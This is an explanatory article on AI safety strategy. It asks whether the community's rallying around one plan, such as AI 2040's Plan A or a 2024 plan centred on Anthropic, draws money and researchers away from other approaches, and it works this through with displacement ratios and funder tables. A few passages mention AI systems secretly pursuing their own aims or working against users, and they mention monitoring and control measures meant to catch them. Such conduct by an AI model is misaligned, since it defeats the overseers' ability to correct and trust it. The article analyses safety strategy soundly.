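# Does rallying around a single plan crowd out other approaches to AI safety?

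## What it means to rally around one plan

AI safety covers research, policy work and campaigning that aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. People in the field disagree about how to do that, and about whether to rally around one plan. Rallying around a plan means that many people and organisations publicly commit to it as the main thing to support, even if it has known flaws. Supporters argue that a shared plan coordinates effort and exposes gaps. Critics answer that it draws money, people, attention and space on the political agenda away from approaches that might turn out better. This is called crowding out, a term from economics, where it describes private investment shrinking when governments borrow heavily.

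### The AI safety community

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the community to two older movements. The rationalists gathered around the website LessWrong, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others took superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at everything) seriously well before the mainstream did. Effective altruism grew out of Oxford philosophy circles and tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Its most influential funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has given more than $530 million to work on risks from advanced AI since making them an official focus in 2016. It also funds Justen's employer, as Justen discloses.

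Some of the people most worried about AI also build it. Seven senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership to take safety seriously enough. The community has disagreed about Anthropic since then. People close to Yudkowsky tend to consider it hypocritical for advancing a dangerous technology, while those close to Coefficient Giving tend to see it as a cautious company whose position at the frontier lets it do safety research and put pressure on its rivals.

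Academics form a looser group. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them with no company affiliation. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Among campaigners, the British non-profit ControlAI sponsors popular YouTube creators. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views when all the videos on the group's own channel had drawn about 8,000 in total. Campaigners' goals also differ. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some demand an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, while others mainly want the public to see that time may be short.

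The community has no formal membership, assembly or leader, so no body can adopt a plan on behalf of everyone in it. Coefficient Giving decides on its own grants but has no authority over what Anthropic trains. The companies compete with one another, which makes agreement hard even where they share a worry. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a mechanism through which the leading laboratories could slow or pause training together. According to the account from Fudan University, an announcement followed of meetings with officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors to discuss which options were feasible.

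Three public texts from the spring of 2023 suggest that agreement about AI risk did not extend to a plan for reducing it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that this was too little and that everything should shut down. The third text, from the Center for AI Safety, said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and proposed no steps. Leading academics and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

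Rallying therefore has to happen through separate decisions, such as a funder changing its priorities, a researcher taking a different job, a campaign group adopting the plan's central demand, or a widely read blogger endorsing it. Some members of the community have still proposed a centralised plan. But since the community doesn't vote on plans, it can rally around one only partly, or with no clear date.

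### Plans, approaches and portfolios

A plan is a stated sequence of steps meant to lead from the present to safe advanced AI, along with the conditions each step needs. An approach is any line of work that might contribute to safe AI, whether or not it belongs to a plan. Examples of approaches include interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and the design of devices that let one country check what another's data centres are doing.

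The portfolio is the set of approaches the community supports at a given time, and how much effort each one gets. The community always has a portfolio, because its money and people always go somewhere, but it can have one without having a plan. For example, a funder who gives to twenty unrelated projects has a varied portfolio, but may never have written down what must go right, and in what order, for those projects to together make AI safe.

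A single plan can also include several approaches. A breadth-first plan, for example, consists of several routes, chosen so that some still work when the assumptions behind others fail. A community that rallied around such a plan might still pursue a wide range of approaches. Crowding out is most worrying when the favoured plan depends on a single chain of events and the approaches outside it rest on quite different assumptions.

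### AI 2040 and its lettered options

The most detailed recent candidate for a shared plan is *AI 2040*, released on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit. The same group had published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the course *AI 2040* recommends, Plan A, the least bad plan they know of. The work is a story with dates, backed by over a dozen supplements on topics such as verification and economics. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* states that carrying out the plan is a recommendation and that the effects that follow in the story are predictions.

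In the story the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the proposal as a "verified slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, set out four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism:

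- Buy time. The deal forbids an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress runs away. Development pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts, and the pause can last indefinitely if alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend) remains unsolved.
- Publish the research. Companies disclose how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
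- Spread the technology, so that several companies in several countries reach the frontier together.
- Keep the progress reversible. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since signing.

The third principle mostly follows from the first two, since rivals catch up when the leaders slow down and publish. The fourth addresses a danger the other three create. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so a race that restarted after a few years would run faster than the one the deal had stopped.

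The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. They compare it with four other courses open to an American president:

| Option | Frontier AI in the United States | Policy towards China |
|---|---|---|
| A: coordinated slowdown | About a decade of slower, published research | A deal that both sides can verify |
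| B: sabotage | Safety measures that use up the American lead | Sabotage of Chinese projects, to buy more time |
| C: burn the lead | Safety measures that cost at most a few months | A race that the United States still intends to win |
| D: race | As fast as the companies can go | An all-out race |
| S: shutdown | A halt | A deal to stop |

B, C and D can each begin with negotiations. In the authors' short versions of these futures, the talks fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance. The authors have some sympathy for S, but they expect a shutdown to be unstable and hard to win support for, as Mowshowitz explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

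Plan A has drawn praise, but it is less clear whether anyone has rallied around it. Many of the commentators whose reactions Mowshowitz collected call it the most thorough plan available, and at least one says this is because there are so few serious contenders. Mowshowitz recommends reading the plan but declines to endorse it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, doubts that it would work as written and hopes that an attempt would frighten governments into a shutdown. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

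The authors also asked for rival plans. The day after the release, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post on further research, argued that nobody had publicly worked through a rival proposal in comparable depth, and asked for scenarios of an indefinite halt, a domestic-first slowdown, arms control for AI chips and a joint international project. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, relays Kokotajlo's idea that the plan should serve as a minimum standard for other visions to beat. If people write rival plans in response, AI 2040 will have helped other approaches rather than crowding them out.

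Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on AI 2040, reused "Plan A" and "Plan C" with different meanings later in 2026, in an essay against the view that safety-minded companies should stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reads the new Plan A as combining AI 2040's A and S with any other route to a global pause, and the new Plan C as everything else. Vitalik (2026), who criticises the new Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes its main idea as the "good" AI companies building powerful systems first, working on making them safe, and releasing them just before less careful companies catch up. In AI 2040, Plan C is instead a government's policy, and the rival is China.

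If a donor moves a grant from shutdown campaigning to work on a verified slowdown, the money moves between plans in AI 2040's terms but stays within one plan in Alexander's. Plainer names for the main options are pause plans, which aim to slow or halt AI development by international agreement, and lead plans, in which safety-minded companies stay ahead and use their lead to do alignment research. Some positions fall between the two. For example, Alexander's second choice, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves.

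### Measuring crowding out

A community that rallies around one plan crowds out other approaches if it leaves them with less than they would otherwise have had, and crowds them in if it leaves them with more. Nobody can observe what they would otherwise have had, so any figure for either effect is an estimate.

The displacement ratio puts a size on the loss. It divides what other approaches lose by what the favoured plan gains, with both measured against the case without rallying:

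displacement ratio = (others without rallying − others with rallying) ÷ (plan with rallying − plan without rallying)

Take an invented community that counts its effort in units, which could be researcher-years or millions of dollars.

| | Without rallying | With rallying | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured plan | 60 | 120 | +60 |
| Other approaches | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Total | 160 | 200 | +40 |

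The ratio is 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33. For every three units the plan gained, other approaches lost one, and the remaining two were new effort that the rallying brought in. So the plan did crowd out other approaches, even though total effort rose by 40. When the plan gains effort, a ratio of 0 means the other approaches lost nothing, a ratio of 1 means the plan's entire gain came from them, and a ratio above 1 means total effort fell. The ratio is negative when there is crowding in, because the other approaches grow too.

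Critics of a popular plan often point to a fall in the other approaches' share of all effort, but that share can fall whether those approaches lose effort, gain it or see no change. In this example, their share falls from 62.5% to 40%. If the rallying had brought in far more newcomers, so that the plan ended with 190 units and the others with 110, the others' share would have fallen further, to under 37%, even though they would have had 10 units more than without the rallying.

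Comparing one year with the next can mislead in the other direction, by hiding a loss. If the other approaches grew from 70 units to 80, but would have reached 100 without the plan because the field was growing, they have lost 20 units.

The ratio measures the amount of effort, not its quality, so the 20 lost units could be the community's weakest projects or its best. It also depends on what counts as part of the plan. Devices for checking data centres serve Plan A but would also serve chip arms control, so a grant to build them could count as a gain for the favoured plan or for one of its rivals.

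### Why the loss is hard to weigh

People working on AI safety have no reliable odds for each plan, which would let them estimate roughly how much a lost unit of effort had set them back. They work under deep uncertainty, meaning that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. Kokotajlo and Soares both expect superintelligence to be extremely dangerous. But Kokotajlo thinks that AI systems at the level of human experts could probably solve alignment if they had years to do it, while Soares expects people working with such systems to settle on wrong answers. The journalist Timothy Lee, whose reaction Mowshowitz also collected, rejects the premise that superintelligence would bring near-omnipotence. Averaging the three men's probabilities would hide that they disagree about what intelligence can do.

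An approach that looks like a waste of money in one of these pictures may be the only one that works in another. How much it suffers when a community rallies around a different plan depends on which resources it loses. The simplest case is money and people. A grant or a year of a researcher's work can go to only one place at a time, though a popular plan may also attract donors and recruits who would otherwise have stayed away. Attention and criticism are also scarce. Reviewers who spend a summer on the details of one plan leave others unread, so mistakes in those plans remain.

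Early convergence crowds out other approaches by changing what people believe. People who see respected colleagues agree may stop looking for alternatives, and then nobody produces the evidence that would have shown the agreement to be wrong. Direct damage occurs when steps that advance one plan make another less likely to succeed, for instance by harming relations with a government or company whose cooperation the other plan needs. The other plan could keep all its money and researchers, for a displacement ratio of zero, and still be worse off.

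## The case for a shared plan, even a flawed one

Supporters of a shared plan accept the risk of such losses because they doubt that separate efforts will add up to safety. The most explicit version of their case is a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, by someone with a business background who had recently moved into AI safety. The writer asked about 30 people in the field what the overall plan was and found no consensus. Many of them did not think of their work as part of a larger plan at all. The writer concluded that the community needed a comprehensive, centralised, high-level plan, and that even a seriously flawed one would be better than none.

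### Why local successes may not add up

A comprehensive plan, in this sense, is one that would make AI safe if people completed every step. *What makes a good AI safety plan*, by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, sets the same standard and adds that the steps should cover misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control.

The forum author applies the standard by imagining that existing projects succeed completely. Redwood Research, a non-profit, might find a way to keep control of a superintelligence that was working against its users, but somebody would still have to get every developer to adopt the technique. Academics at the Center for Human-Compatible AI might solve alignment with a new training method, but companies would still have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars rebuilding their systems around it. The United States and China might agree to stop racing but have no way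 to enforce the agreement on each other or anyone else.

Each case leaves out what people in the field call the deployment problem. The forum author describes it as the question of who makes every developer adopt a solution once somebody has found one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had written about it in 2022, comparing AI developers to people racing through a minefield where one mistake could kill everyone. Even if making a system safe took only 10% more effort, every developer would have to make that effort.

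An example with invented numbers shows why the omission could matter. Suppose researchers have a 40% chance of finding a safe method and, if they find one, there is a 10% chance that every developer adopts it. The chance of both is 4%. Doubling the chance of finding a method to 80% raises the total to 8%, while raising the chance of adoption to 50% brings it to 20%. A community that had never written down the adoption step might keep working on finding a method.

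The calculation assumes that safety depends on every step, and Karnofsky doubts that it does. His *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* starts from the view that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety community stops growing. He therefore prefers a playbook, a set of moves that would each help a little if it went fairly well and a lot if it went very well, even if people neglected the others. His four moves are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. (He discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president.) He would have people try several, do more of what works, and choose between them mostly by personal fit. He recognises that people who think the starting odds are much lower see a need for something more like a plan.

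The worse the default outcome is, the more the community loses by working without a plan. If disaster is nearly certain unless several things go right together, one missing step can make the rest of the work worthless. Uncoordinated efforts still do most of the good they could when each one helps separately.

It is also unclear how neglected the deployment problem was. The forum author suggests that under 5% of the community might be working on it when the right figure might be 33%, but says that both numbers are arbitrary. The author's brief search found *A Narrow Path*, a plan for a 20-year halt to superintelligence, enforced by international bodies. In May 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda focused on the ability to restrict dangerous AI development. AI 2040's Plan A, which came later and is the best-known plan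 in the field, centres on enforcing a deal that both sides can verify. People filled this gap by writing plans, without the rest of the community first uniting behind one.

### Finding gaps and duplicated work

The forum author uses "centralised plan" to mean one whose current version everybody can find. The post compares researchers without one to a craftsman who spends months carving a door for a new community centre, then finds that the building is an open pavilion with no walls. Leaders of organisations who talk regularly might avoid duplicating work and still fail to notice that nobody needs it. With a public plan, people could see which work is unconnected to the rest, which is duplicated and which nobody is doing. Newcomers would gain the most, since they cannot simply ask the leaders what to study.

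The plan should also be high-level enough to state in a sentence, with more detail available for anyone who wants it. In the author's sample plan, the community solves misalignment, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents, then enforces the solutions worldwide. The author admits that this glosses over much of the difficulty and offers it only to show what a plan might look like.

Several guides to the field have since done part of this job without choosing a plan. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists research agendas, with the reason each might help, the people involved and an estimate of full-time staff. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, which the think tank Rethink Priorities commissioned, sets out project ideas and the organisations already working on each. BlueDot Impact's June 2025 guide sorts the ideas in more than 50 plans into a handful of routes, including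 international deterrence, responsible companies racing ahead, and making society resilient enough to survive powerful AI. A newcomer or a funder can use any of these to find work that few people are doing.

But readers can't judge from a map whether an agenda with few researchers needs more. An agenda with ten researchers may have five too many if it is a dead end, or need a hundred more if everything depends on it. Deciding requires a view on which routes are most likely to work, which a plan provides. That view can also lead to crowding out, because judging that one agenda needs more people usually implies that another can spare them.

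### Publishing a plan with known flaws

The forum author's boldest claim is that a plan's flaws are useful. If the best plan anyone has contains an obvious flaw, that flaw should attract money and talent, because there is nothing better to work on. People would then repair the plan or replace it.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had tried something similar in January 2025. His *What's the short timeline plan?* began from the possibility that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company. He thought the existing public plans were insufficient for such short timelines and that it was becoming irresponsible to act without a clear plan. He asked what anyone could advise a company that believed in the 2027 date but would accept a delay of at most three months.

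His own plan had two minimum goals: nobody should be able to steal the model, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research should not secretly pursue its own aims without being caught or stopped. The first layer of measures to reach them included tight security, close monitoring of what models do, and keeping their written reasoning readable by humans. He put interpretability in a second layer because he thought waiting for fundamental breakthroughs was too risky on that schedule. He called the post low-effort and wanted others to do better. He also suggested a prize for the best plan and urged companies to publish theirs, without the secrets, so outsiders could criticise them.

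The criticism Hobbhahn received is some evidence that a shared plan can be useful even if it is flawed. The first commenter pointed out that he had assumed governments would not react in time, and so had left out work such as briefing senior officials or preparing designs for an international project. Hobbhahn replied that he would like to see someone write that plan. Another reader objected to his claim that leaving out any measure in the plan's first layer would very likely lead to catastrophe. Hobbhahn conceded the point and reframed it as a claim about how much risk humanity should accept.

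AI 2040, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, drew a similar response. A week after its release, John Jerome praised its verification system but noted that officials could still explain away whatever evidence it produced. He proposed a standard of behaviour for those officials. An older contest on the narrower technical problem of getting AI models to reveal what they know suggests that prizes help. Peter Gebauer's *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans* (2025) reports that the older contest's organisers paid out $275,000, partly for counterarguments they had missed in hundreds of hours of their own thinking.

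These cases show that a published plan can quickly attract useful criticism. The forum author also predicts that funders and researchers will then move to repair the flaws, but none of these cases shows that happening. They also didn't require people to rally around a single plan. Hobbhahn asked for many plans from many people, and his readers improved his without committing to it.

A plan may also help when little in it is new. In AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, remarks that most of Google DeepMind's published approach would be familiar to anyone in the field, and asks what the point of it was. Albanie, one of its authors, answers that a lack of novelty might be a sign of a mature field. If so, technical researchers had already informally reached a fair amount of agreement. Manifund's *Contest for better short timeline AGI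 safety plans*, the funding page for Gebauer's proposal, names Google DeepMind's document as the most thorough plan for alignment and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda as the most thorough for governance. Alignment and governance were therefore still covered in separate documents, by organisations with very different views on whether companies should be building AGI at all.

Hobbhahn's request to the companies has had less effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*, none of the companies it reviewed had presented an explicit plan for controlling or aligning superintelligence. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Existential safety was the weakest of the six areas, and no company scored above a D+. The institute campaigns on AI risk and is not neutral, but the experts set the grades. The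 AI Futures Project, by contrast, spent most of its time for a year on AI 2040 to work through its recommendation step by step. By July 2026, outsiders had supplied more of the detail Hobbhahn wanted than the companies that would have to act on it.

### Patch it or replace it

The forum author worries that the community is better at finding faults than at proposing alternatives. There is some support for this on AI-Plans, a website where users vote on plans. A visitor in 2025 found only one plan there with a score above zero. The author therefore proposes that a critic of the shared plan should ideally offer a better one, or at least a repair, and that the plan should stay in place until someone does.

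It makes sense to abandon a plan only when a better one is available. Showing that a plan has only a 10% chance of working is not enough reason to drop it, because the alternatives might have a 5% chance. People who attack each proposal in isolation can end up rejecting the best one available.

Requiring critics to propose a replacement plan before they object would do harm. The person best placed to find a fatal flaw often knows one part of the plan very well and little about the rest. An engineer might discover that a country could hide a large data centre from inspectors, which would undermine a verified slowdown, but have no idea what the United States and China should do instead. The finding would still give funders a reason to stop paying for inspections that cannot work, and diplomats a reason to stop relying on them. If critics first had to produce a replacement as detailed as AI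 2040, raising an objection would take an organisation about a year.

The rule also makes continuing the current plan the default, even though the community can always stop. If someone shows that a careful company following a lead plan would have too little time to solve alignment, carrying on could be worse than having no plan, because the company's progress might speed up its rivals. Stopping requires evidence that the plan does net harm, which a critic can provide without designing a better plan.

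The author softens the rule by suggesting that people who are good at finding problems but not at solving them could add to a public list of issues the plan has to overcome. Gebauer's contest would go further by paying for attacks on existing plans and for improvements to single parts of them. With those changes, little remains of the rule except the sensible request that critics say what they are comparing the plan with. A community might still apply the rule more strictly than that, since people who have publicly committed to a plan may not welcome a list of reasons why it will fail.

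### Whether a plan can absorb its alternatives

Two of the objections that the forum post raises to its own proposal concern crowding out. The first is that directing resources to one plan this early might exclude the unintuitive idea that has the best chance of working. The second is that a single plan is a single point of failure. If the plan is based on a misunderstanding of how AI will develop, the whole field could make the same mistake at once. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's plan depends on and argues that the plan fails if any one of them is not met.

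The author replies that the plan can take these worries into account. If the community agrees to pursue many approaches, that becomes the plan. If it fears a single point of failure, it can decide how much to spend on alternatives. The author suspects that most objections will turn out to be improvements to the plan.

Taken far enough, this reply makes the proposal impossible to reject but removes most of its benefits. A plan that includes every approach at its present size crowds nothing out, but it also gives no one a reason to change what they work on. A researcher who consults it learns only that all the current work is worthwhile, and a funder learns nothing about what to fund next.

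The author clearly wants more than that, as the example of the deployment problem shows. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, 50 of them (5%) on deployment. Reaching the author's illustrative 33% without new recruits would mean moving 280 people from other work, a displacement ratio of 1. Reaching it without moving anyone would take about 418 recruits, all working on deployment. Either way, somebody must decide that the next person is more useful there than in interpretability or campaigning.

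BlueDot Impact argues that a specific enough plan should probably exclude a number of people who now work in AI safety, because its details would show them that they are not contributing to it. The forum author accepts a milder version of this and expects a rational community to direct more resources to the primary plan than to the alternatives.

A plan can rank approaches and still keep some money in reserve, which is a middle course between including every approach and betting everything on one. One suggestion is for the community to spend two years on a wide search and then concentrate on whatever has done best. This would direct effort because funders would know when to start narrowing. It would work well for approaches that show results within two years, but badly for any whose value appears only when AI systems are much more capable.

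A reserve for alternatives has a similar weakness. It protects rival approaches that the planners know about and take seriously, so it is a reasonable answer to the single point of failure. It does less for unintuitive ideas, because most of the people handing out the reserve would find them unpromising. Writing the worry into the plan helps only if somebody has the power to fund work that the plan's supporters think is mistaken.

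### Whether the community could adopt one

Another objection is that no shared plan could win enough support to matter. One person who has tried to coordinate American AI safety advocates found it somewhat helpful but limited. Organisations have different funders, principles and interests, and sharing what they are working on does not lead them to drop it for a single common task.

People working on AI safety disagree deeply about the main threats and how to respond to them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. *What AI safety plans are there?* (2025), an attempt to list every written plan, includes both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Yudkowsky's call in *Time* to shut everything down. People who hold these positions already know about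 each other's, so better information is unlikely to make them agree.

The forum author considers the difficulty of reaching consensus one of the strongest objections to a shared plan, and proposes a living document as the solution. People with relevant knowledge would debate each disputed part on the forum, readers would vote, and the winning ideas would go into the main plan. The vote could show what forum readers prefer, but it would not oblige a funder who disagreed to change its grants, let alone oblige an AI company to change its training runs.

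Even a public position may commit AI companies to very little. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. But the Future of Life Institute found that every such call depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify. The calls did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Over the same period Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own.

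A supporter can answer that a plan does not need everyone to follow it. If it ranks priorities well, a large funder and a few research groups could do more good by following it than they did before, unless the plan needs some minimum level of support to work at all. Supporters can also use grants, jobs and prizes to give organisations a reason to change direction, though those that change for the money may drop the plan when the money stops. Gebauer put the cost of a contest at between about $50,000 and $250,000, which is small by the standards of the field.

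One participant in the discussion about advocates noted that many more people agree on the risks than on the solutions, and suggested rallying around something narrower: red lines, meaning specific dangers that no developer may create. Rival governments might accept them, and most AI companies have already endorsed the idea in principle. But the existing red lines are too vague to enforce, and making them precise would bring back some of the disagreements that the vague version avoids. Red lines also don't provide a way to make AI safe, so they could form part of a plan but wouldn't be the complete route that the forum author wanted.

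If the objection about consensus is right and hardly anyone would follow a shared plan, there is less reason to fear that the plan would crowd out other approaches. Both problems can still occur together if support is uneven. A major funder might move its grants to a plan while the companies and governments it relies on ignore it. Other approaches would then lose money and staff, and the plan would still lack the cooperation it needed to succeed.

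## How a favoured plan draws away money and researchers

Other approaches lose money and staff through many ordinary decisions that favour the same plan, and rarely because somebody shuts them down. People treat a popular plan as a guide to which work is useful, and funders who accept it move grants towards the steps it needs. Job seekers notice where the grants and vacancies are and learn the skills those jobs require. New organisations hire them, then train the next recruits in the same skills. If the funders change their minds a few years later, they may find few people ready to do other work.

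Some of these signals are public. 80,000 Hours kept recommending Anthropic to talented engineers even after the company turned to commercial products. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the call included a list of initiatives Coefficient wants to fund, with support ranging from $200,000 to more than $200 million. This gives prospective founders a good reason to look at that list first when deciding what kind of organisation to start.

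Organisations can form around an approach quickly. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute all date from 2023, and all work mainly on evaluations, which test whether an AI model has dangerous abilities. In a September 2025 count of the field, they had about 100 technical staff between them, roughly a sixth of the technical researchers counted.

### When the pool is fixed and when it can grow

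The number of experienced researchers hardly changes within a year. If a plan needs a hundred of them by next summer, nearly all must leave other work. Money is more flexible, because existing donors can give more and new ones can appear. The supply of newcomers is somewhere in between, because there are plenty of potential recruits, but they need time to learn and experienced people to supervise them.

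Other approaches can lose a lot without anyone leaving them, because newcomers choose where to start. Suppose 600 people do technical research, 200 on the favoured plan and 400 on everything else, and the total grows by 21% a year, the rate for technical staff in the 2025 count. About 463 people will join over three years. If they split in the same proportions as existing researchers, 309 of them will go to the other approaches.

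Suppose that the community rallies and all 463 join the plan. The other approaches still have their 400 researchers, but they have 309 fewer than they would have had, and the displacement ratio is 1. If the plan's popularity also attracts 300 people who would not otherwise have entered the field, the ratio falls to about 0.5, but the other approaches still have 309 fewer researchers than they would have had.

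### The 2024 plan

The most direct testimony that something like this has happened comes from *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of quickly written posts from April. Its author helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise to test their models and to halt development if they find dangerous abilities. The posts set out the plan for AI safety as the author understood it in mid-2024:

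1. Buy time, mainly through voluntary commitments by companies and agreed red lines. A less attractive way was for a careful company to win the race by enough to have many months to spare.
2. Build AI systems that are powerful, but not too powerful, and get useful research out of them. The methods for aligning or controlling them could be makeshift, provided they worked on models that doubled or tripled researchers' productivity.
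3. Turn that help into technical and policy solutions. People put the least effort into this step, and many hoped to improvise.

The plan relied on several assumptions. The first was that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, although there might be enough political will for commitments that allowed a pause once the danger was obvious. The second was that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI assistance. The third was that they could get a lot of useful work out of fairly weak systems, even with methods that would fail on stronger ones. The last was that they could describe the remaining problems clearly enough to hand them to AI, even if it was only good at tasks with easily checked answers.

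Under this plan, the community had four priorities. The first was to invest heavily in Anthropic, as a place to do research, a pioneer of voluntary commitments and a way to take part in important decisions. The second was to steer skilled people into evaluations, which would build political will and show when a company's commitments applied. The third was to develop alignment and control methods by testing them on current models. The fourth was to prepare research that was not yet feasible, such as ambitious interpretability, so that AI systems could do it later.

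Two of the assumptions left little reason to fund rival approaches. Someone who thought a halt was infeasible would see little point in funding a campaign for one, and someone who thought people could not solve alignment unaided would see little point in funding theoretical work that might take decades.

The author believes the community largely carried out this plan and put great effort into all four priorities. By 2026, the results looked worse than the author had hoped. Most companies' safety policies were weaker or vaguer than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had loosened its own. Interpretability and several other ambitious research agendas had not produced major results.

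The community had also concentrated its talent. In 2024, by the author's estimate, Anthropic employed more of the field's skill-weighted talent than any other organisation, though less than half of the total. By 2026 it clearly employed a majority. The author does not consider this bad in itself, because if the main hope is for Anthropic to win by enough that it can use safer but less competitive methods, talent has to go there. It is bad if Anthropic is wrong about important questions, if profit or status distorts its judgement, or if it cannot make good use of more people. Either way, the author finds it sad that the community no longer really exists independently of one company.

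The later posts give a reason to think the concentration may have helped. In 2024 many people doubted that Anthropic could keep up with rivals that had far more computing power, which made any plan that depended on its success look weak. The author considers such plans substantially more plausible now that Anthropic's best models compete with OpenAI's. Other approaches may still have lost out, but the better prospects of these plans affect whether that loss was worth it.

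### What the testimony can establish

One reader replied that this was "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, not the whole field's plan. The reader added that much of the work of Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had been an attempt to make sure other plans could happen too. If so, the plan's popularity in one circle gave people outside it a reason to support the alternatives, which is the opposite of crowding them out.

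Another reader called the claim about independence an exaggeration, since many AI safety organisations exist besides Anthropic. If the real complaint was that too many of them are too friendly to Anthropic, this reader wanted that stated directly. The two complaints are about different losses, because an organisation can keep all its staff and still be reluctant to criticise a company it favours.

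A third possibility raised in the same discussion was that independent organisations might exist but have little influence unless they are close to a leading company. One participant thought this was false for governance, public opinion and forecasting but plausible for technical work. Many of the most worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, and the companies publish some of their findings late or not at all. A small independent group may therefore spend months on a result that a company already has, which would make its research less valuable even if its headcount stayed the same.

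The claimed shift from a plurality to a majority is an informed insider's impression, given without headcounts or skill weights. Even if it is accurate, other organisations may have gained staff too, since the whole field was growing.

Whether the others lost out depends on where Anthropic's recruits would otherwise have gone. The author attributes the concentration to Anthropic's commercial success and to several waves of departures from OpenAI, both of which could have happened without any shared plan. A small non-profit loses a researcher when someone turns down its job offer to join Anthropic, but independent organisations lose nobody when the recruit would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI. Surveying Anthropic's recruits about the other offers they were considering would help to separate these cases.

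The 2024 plan also differs from the kind of plan supporters of rallying want, because it was one person's reconstruction of a strategy that many people seemed to share, with no official version to endorse or attack. The episode suggests that a community can concentrate its effort without rallying publicly around a plan. A published plan might have increased that concentration, or helped people notice the neglected third step sooner.

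### Where the money comes from

Manifund, which runs an online platform for charitable grants, keeps a list of the main funders of AI safety. Its November 2026 figures suggest that the pool of money is growing fast:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
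| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | about 17 | about 53 |

The total of the rows rises from about $566 million to $1.85 billion. The true increase is probably smaller, because Coefficient's figure for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including those from biology, and Macroscopic's includes animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate, since it had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Some money is also counted twice because several funders pass grants through one another. Coefficient's public database has the opposite problem, since it omits some large grants.

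Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and should supply about 54% in 2026. As long as one funder provides most of the money, its view of which plan is best matters more than anybody else's. The newer funders reduce that dependence less than the table suggests, because some of their money also comes from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient. He is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is one of the donors to Lightcone Commons.

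But different people decide how that money is spent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, and the other donor to its round, Jaan Tallinn, prioritises restricting AI through measures such as speed limits and off-switches. Lightcone Commons has fifteen evaluators, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a shutdown, and Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2040. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Researchers whose approach Coefficient's staff find unpromising can therefore apply to people with quite different views.

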